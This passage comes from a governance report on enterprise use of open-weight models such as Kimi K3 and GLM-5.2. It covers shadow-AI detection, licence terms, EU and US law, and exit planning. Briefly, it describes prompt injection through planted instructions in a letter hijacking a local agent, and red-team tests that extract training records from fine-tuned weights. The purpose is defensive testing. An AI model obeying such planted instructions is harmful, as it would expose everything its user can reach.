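These controls don't cover models that employees run without the company's knowledge. Such use could be common. By Morgan's figure, 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on some desktops, although some of those installations may be approved. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) warns that many organisations adopting open-weight models aren't addressing the risks.

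A model on a laptop can be safer for the company's data than a public chatbot, since the text may never leave the machine. But the employee may have skipped the malware checks, and the company has no log of the model's use. The risk grows if the employee connects the model to tools. NIST notes that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and has broad access, so an attacker who plants an instruction could reach everything the employee can.

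A company can find much of this use with tools it already has:

- Software inventories show programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp.
- A search for very large files ending in .gguf or .safetensors finds downloaded weights.
- Network records show large downloads from Hugging Face.
- A scan of the internal network finds model servers that accept requests from other machines.
- Cloud bills show rented accelerators.

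Some models will still go undetected. An employee can rename a file or use a personal laptop. A supplier can build an open-weight model into its product without saying so, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, so the company has to ask suppliers directly. A cost threshold like the one in DoorDash's count would also miss a free model on a developer's laptop.

The National Law Review lists updating asset inventories as one of the practical steps that follow from NIST's draft profile on cybersecurity and AI. A useful entry for each model would include its owner, its exact version, the data it can reach and the credentials it holds. Punishing everyone who reports an unapproved model would discourage honest answers. The insurer would probably learn more by giving staff a month to register models without penalty and providing an approved service good enough to replace most of those models.

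### How to check the limits

A company can test its permissions with a fake salary file. It should give the file the same permissions as the real one, then have ordinary employees try to get its contents from the assistant. It could also give a test account access to the file, withdraw that access and time how long the assistant keeps using the file to answer that account. To test the other limits, an engineer can assume that a letter with planted instructions has hijacked the model, and replace the model with a program that attempts each forbidden action.

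To test whether fine-tuned weights reveal customer data, the insurer could add 100 invented customer records to the training data and ask specialists to extract them from the finished model. If the specialists recovered none, the true recovery rate for similar records would probably be below 3%, but only for the methods they tried. Public tests of this kind on models as large as Kimi K3 would show how much secrecy fine-tuned weights need. These tests should compare an attacker who holds the weights with one who can only query the model, and records that appear once in the training data with records that appear many times.

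## Will licences and laws let the company keep using the model?

A company can lose the right to run a model even if it controls every employee's access to it, because that right depends on the developer's licence and on governments. Neither the developer nor a government can delete the weights from the company's servers, but a business with auditors, regulators and large customers can't keep using a model unlawfully.

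### Two licences, clause by clause

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a short text that software developers have used for decades. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. Both licences grant nearly the same broad permission, but Moonshot's has more conditions.

| Subject | GLM-5.2 (MIT licence) | Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use, copy, modify, distribute and sell, free of charge | The same, and it names deployment and fine-tuning |
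| Notices | Keep the copyright and permission notices in copies | The same |
| Compliance with law | No clause | Use must comply with applicable laws |
| Selling access to the model | No further condition | Separate agreement if the group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months |
| Credit in products | None | "Kimi K3" prominently displayed in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
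| Internal use | No special rule | Exempt from the agreement and the credit |
| Warranty | None for the software | None for the software or its output |

Moonshot's terms have tightened over time. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the credit requirement to the MIT text, as Willison notes, and the separate agreement first appeared with K3. Z.ai can be more generous because free downloads advertise its API and platform business, which brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价* (September 2026), a Chinese business article. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is stricter than Moonshot with small firms. Companies that use its M3 model commercially must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax even if they earn less than $20 million a year from the product.

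The MIT and K3 licences have no end date, and neither lets the developer change the terms for copies people already hold. But unlike the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, neither says the permission is irrevocable, which leaves some room for argument if a developer tries to withdraw it. A company should save the licence text with the weights and record the download date, so that it can later prove which terms it accepted.

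The K3 terms may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot can license each of its models as it likes and the credit clause refers to K3 by name. Before the company installs K3.1 Pro, its lawyers should compare the licence file in that model's repository with the K3 text. They should do the same for a copy that someone else has fine-tuned, because that person may have added conditions to Moonshot's. Cooley warns that some open-weight licences restrict the use of a model's output to train competing models, and that a few require modified versions to carry the same open terms.

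### One insurance group, two licences

The insurer's internal assistant is the simplest case. The MIT licence lets the insurer run GLM-5.2 for its claims staff without asking permission. The insurer can do the same with K3, because Moonshot AI exempts internal use from the agreement and credit requirements.

However, the exemption covers only use that doesn't make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities" available to third parties. A summary that only an analyst reads stays inside the company, but if the analyst pastes a paragraph of it into a letter to the claimant, the output has reached a third party and the exemption may no longer apply.

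Losing the exemption would create a duty only if the insurer also met one of the other tests. It doesn't sell access to a model, so it wouldn't need an agreement. It's less clear whether the credit requirement would apply. If the insurer's motor policies bring in $30 million a month and K3 helps write the claims letters, Moonshot could argue that the insurer uses K3 for a service above the $20 million threshold. The insurer could reply that customers pay for insurance, not for K3. The licence doesn't settle this, but it gives an address for questions, and the insurer should get an answer in writing.

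A chatbot that answers policyholders' questions raises the same doubt about the credit. Offering the chatbot shouldn't count as selling the model, because Moonshot excludes products that embed the model "within specific features". Displaying K3's name takes almost no technical work, but some insurers may not want to advertise that a Chinese model processes their customers' messages. GLM-5.2 would need no credit on screen.

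The licences differ most when a subsidiary serves outside clients. If a large insurer's subsidiary sells brokers an API for sending their own prompts to K3, that counts as "Model as a Service" under K3's licence, because the brokers have meaningful control over the inputs. The $20 million test counts the whole group's revenue, so the insurer would exceed it even if the subsidiary earned only $50,000. The subsidiary would need Moonshot's agreement before offering the API.

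If any affiliate runs such a business and the group passes the revenue test, the licence also requires the parent company to have an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". The definition covers access to language models in general, not only K3, so a subsidiary that sold access to GLM-5.2 could oblige its parent to get Moonshot's permission for a K3 chatbot. The parent's purely internal assistant would remain exempt.

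An agreement could be expensive. Moonshot sought up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage, and 30% was an opening demand to very large companies. At 30%, a subsidiary that earned $3 million a year from a K3 service would owe $900,000. TMTPost adds that the cloud companies and Moonshot disagreed about how to count K3's share of a bundled contract and how Moonshot could check usage without seeing customers' data. A subsidiary's own clients might raise the same questions.

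The group could avoid the agreement by using K3 through one of Moonshot's certified hosting partners, because the licence exempts that use too. The group would then no longer host the model itself, and the partner's terms would apply. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using the output of its hosted Kimi models to build anything that competes with them. The K3 download licence has no such rule.

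### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to the developer of a general-purpose model, the company that builds an application with it, and the company that uses the application. An insurer that builds a chatbot around K3 and runs it under its own name will usually have the duties of both builder and user, while Moonshot remains responsible for the model.

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025. Cooley says open-source developers are exempt from some of the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained full power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to TMTPost.

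GLM-5.2's MIT licence fits this exemption, but K3's licence probably doesn't. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

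**Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass the limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Developers often train large models on more than that, so Moonshot may well have the full set of duties for K3, whatever the model's licence. A European company that hosts K3 should therefore ask Moonshot for the documentation the Act entitles it to. If Moonshot failed to comply, the Commission could restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

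Fine-tuning can make a company the provider of a new model, but few companies will fine-tune on the scale required. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company doesn't know how much computation its training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. By the same formula, fine-tuning all of K3 on one billion tokens of claims would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of that threshold. The insurer would need more than five trillion tokens to reach it. Even then, its duties as a model provider would cover only the changes it had made.

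The purpose of the application matters much more. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants and pricing life and health insurance for individuals. Summarising claims letters isn't on the high-risk list. If the insurer turned its assistant into a tool for pricing health policies, it would have to manage the tool's risks, document how it works and assess it against the Act's requirements before using it. The insurer would have these duties because it built the application, even if it had never fine-tuned the model.

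A company that uses a high-risk system must also assign trained people to oversee it, tell affected employees about it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An insurer that uses one to price health policies must first assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these, so a company should check the amended Act before planning around either date.

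For the ordinary chatbot, the insurer's main new duty is to design it so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. This duty comes from the Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Data-protection law also applies, wherever the weights came from.

### American law and American threats

Most of the American measures that companies worry about are proposals. The rules already in force mainly concern government work and exports.

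| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a company that already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order against DeepSeek | In force | Applies to federal civilian agencies, not to private use |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | In force | Restricts DeepSeek and some other Chinese-linked AI on defence contracts |
| Zhipu on the Commerce Department's Entity List | In force since January 2025 | Restricts exports to Zhipu (Z.ai), not the use of its models |
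| Bar on Chinese models in all federal contract work | Recommended by the House chairmen | Contractors would have to remove them from that work |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Threatened | Would endanger any contract with Moonshot; effect on a free download is disputed |

The defence act is the most important of these for contractors. Section 1532 names DeepSeek and also covers developers with specified links to China or other rival governments. A contractor that hosts any Chinese model should have its lawyers check whether the section covers the model's developer. It should also be able to prove that no defence work passes through the model's server, which is easier if defence work and the model use separate networks and accounts.

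A company has to check the licence and the developer separately. For example, GLM-5.2 has the more permissive licence, but its developer, Z.ai, is already under American trade restrictions. An American insurer can still download the model, but the restrictions could matter if its engineers sent Z.ai controlled technology while working with the developer on a fault.

The choice of chip can also create a legal problem. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that a platform with Ascend 910C chips could already run K3 in July. An American group whose Asian subsidiary rents cheap computing should therefore find out which chips the provider uses.

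### The distillation accusations

The threat against Moonshot grew out of claims about how it made K3. On 23 July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

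An advisory is an accusation and a warning, and it doesn't prohibit anyone from using the models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that it is a common technique, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. If Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, Anthropic's contract claim would be against Moonshot or whoever opened the accounts, not against an insurer that downloaded K3 and never agreed to those terms.

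The insurer still faces some legal risk. American trade-secret law can hold people liable for using a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, and a public accusation by three agencies makes it harder for the insurer to claim it didn't know. A claimant would still have to show that its model's answers, which it sells to millions of customers, contain a trade secret, and that seems difficult. But Moonshot gives no warranty against infringement and no indemnity, so the insurer would have to pay for its own defence.

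The accusations matter more as a possible reason for sanctions. If the US Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, Americans generally couldn't do business with it. In a July 2026 analysis of the K3 licence, Interconnected argues that the separate agreement makes companies easier for sanctions to reach, because a firm that has signed a contract with Moonshot and pays it a share of revenue is clearly doing business with it. The Commerce Department could also use its power, rarely used so far, to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries.

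### What a ban could do to weights already on the disk

A company that downloaded K3 for free and never contacted Moonshot is in a stronger position. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, thinks it's unclear whether courts would let the government ban this kind of use under its existing powers. Downloading a model might count as a transfer of information, which is exempt, rather than a service the government can control.

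That argument concerns existing powers, but Congress could pass a new law. The effect on copies companies already have would depend on its wording. A ban on distribution would remove the weights from American sites such as Hugging Face but might let companies keep running their copies. A ban on commercial use would require them to stop. A rule for banks, power companies or federal contractors might not affect anyone else. The House chairmen's recommendations are closest to this last kind.

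An American company that ignored a ban on use would probably also breach the K3 licence, because Moonshot requires users to comply with applicable laws. The MIT licence has no such condition, but the company would be breaking the law with either model.

Companies may get little warning before they have to stop using a model. The June order against Fable 5 took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, and a sanctions order can too. Authorities often allow time to wind down existing business, but a company can't count on it. Customers may also act before any government does. If a large client's contract forbids Chinese models, the insurer has to remove K3 from that client's work even though K3 is still legal.

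The law firm Cooley advises companies to treat a model's foreign origin as part of their normal checks, not as a bar to adoption. This is reasonable for a company that does no federal work, uses the model internally and has no contract with its developer, but less so for a subsidiary that plans to build a product under a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot.

### China's draft export list

China could also restrict the supply of models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

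Under that exemption, the draft wouldn't affect GLM-5.2 or K3 weights that a company has already downloaded. It could affect private versions, such as an unreleased model that Moonshot fine-tuned for a foreign customer and installed on the customer's servers. That would look much more like the overseas deployment the ministry wants to control.

Future open releases are the larger uncertainty. Even under simplified licensing, officials could delay or refuse a release. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal hasn't stopped releases, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

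A developer can also withhold a model's weights for its own reasons. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4* that Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November without its weights and said it would release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". A company that hosts GLM-5.2 may have to wait for that upgrade, and the MIT licence on GLM-5.2 does not oblige Z.ai to release later models on the same terms.

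### Planning the exit before the entry

These risks call for a system that the company can move to another model quickly. The inventory described in the previous section is the place to start. For each model, it should also record:

- the saved licence and the date of the download
- every product and subsidiary that uses the model, and whether its output reaches outsiders
- the country and type of chip it runs on
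- any contract with the developer or a host
- the source of any model-written text in the company's training data

If the insurer tries K3 through Databricks and saves 50,000 good summaries, Databricks' terms could forbid using them later to train a replacement that competes with Kimi. That restriction wouldn't apply to summaries written by the insurer's own staff, or by a copy of K3 downloaded under Moonshot's licence.

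Next, the company should keep each application independent of the model it uses. Applications can send requests to the gateway under a neutral name such as "claims-summary", and the gateway can route them to a particular model. The company should keep prompts, test letters and fine-tuning data in its own storage, in formats that other models can use, so that it can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model.

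A standby model should not share the main model's legal risks. If the insurer runs K3, GLM-5.2 would protect it against a dispute with Moonshot but not against a general ban on Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo would protect it against such a ban, if Ergo's licence suits the insurer's products. The insurer could use a closed model for a few weeks while it installed the new weights, if the data could lawfully leave its servers.

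Then the company has to practise. Twice a year, the insurer could send one working day's traffic to the standby, have claims staff grade a sample blind, and record everything that broke. The time a full switch would take follows from a simple division:

**Weeks to switch = applications to move ÷ applications the team can adapt and retest each week**

If 40 applications use the model and the team can switch four a week, the work takes ten weeks. To meet a 30-day deadline, the insurer would need more people or fewer applications, or it would have to decide in advance which ones to turn off. The hardest applications can take much longer than average. DoorDash estimates up to six months for a deeply embedded model, so the first rehearsal should include the applications that are hardest to switch.

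### What would settle the question

Moonshot could remove much of the doubt about its licence by stating publicly whether a letter that quotes a summary ends the internal-use exemption, whose revenue counts when K3 is only a small part of a service, and whether companies in the same group are third parties to one another. In the meantime, a company with a lot at stake can ask Moonshot for a written answer.

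In the United States, a rule or court judgment would settle whether a company can keep using weights that it downloaded before a ban, without any contract with the developer. In Europe, the AI Office could say whether a licence like K3's qualifies for the open-source exemption. Once China publishes its final export list, companies will be able to judge whether simplified licensing is a formality, especially if developers publish how long approval takes. A company can't hurry any of these decisions, but it can rehearse its response to learn how many weeks it would need if one went against it.
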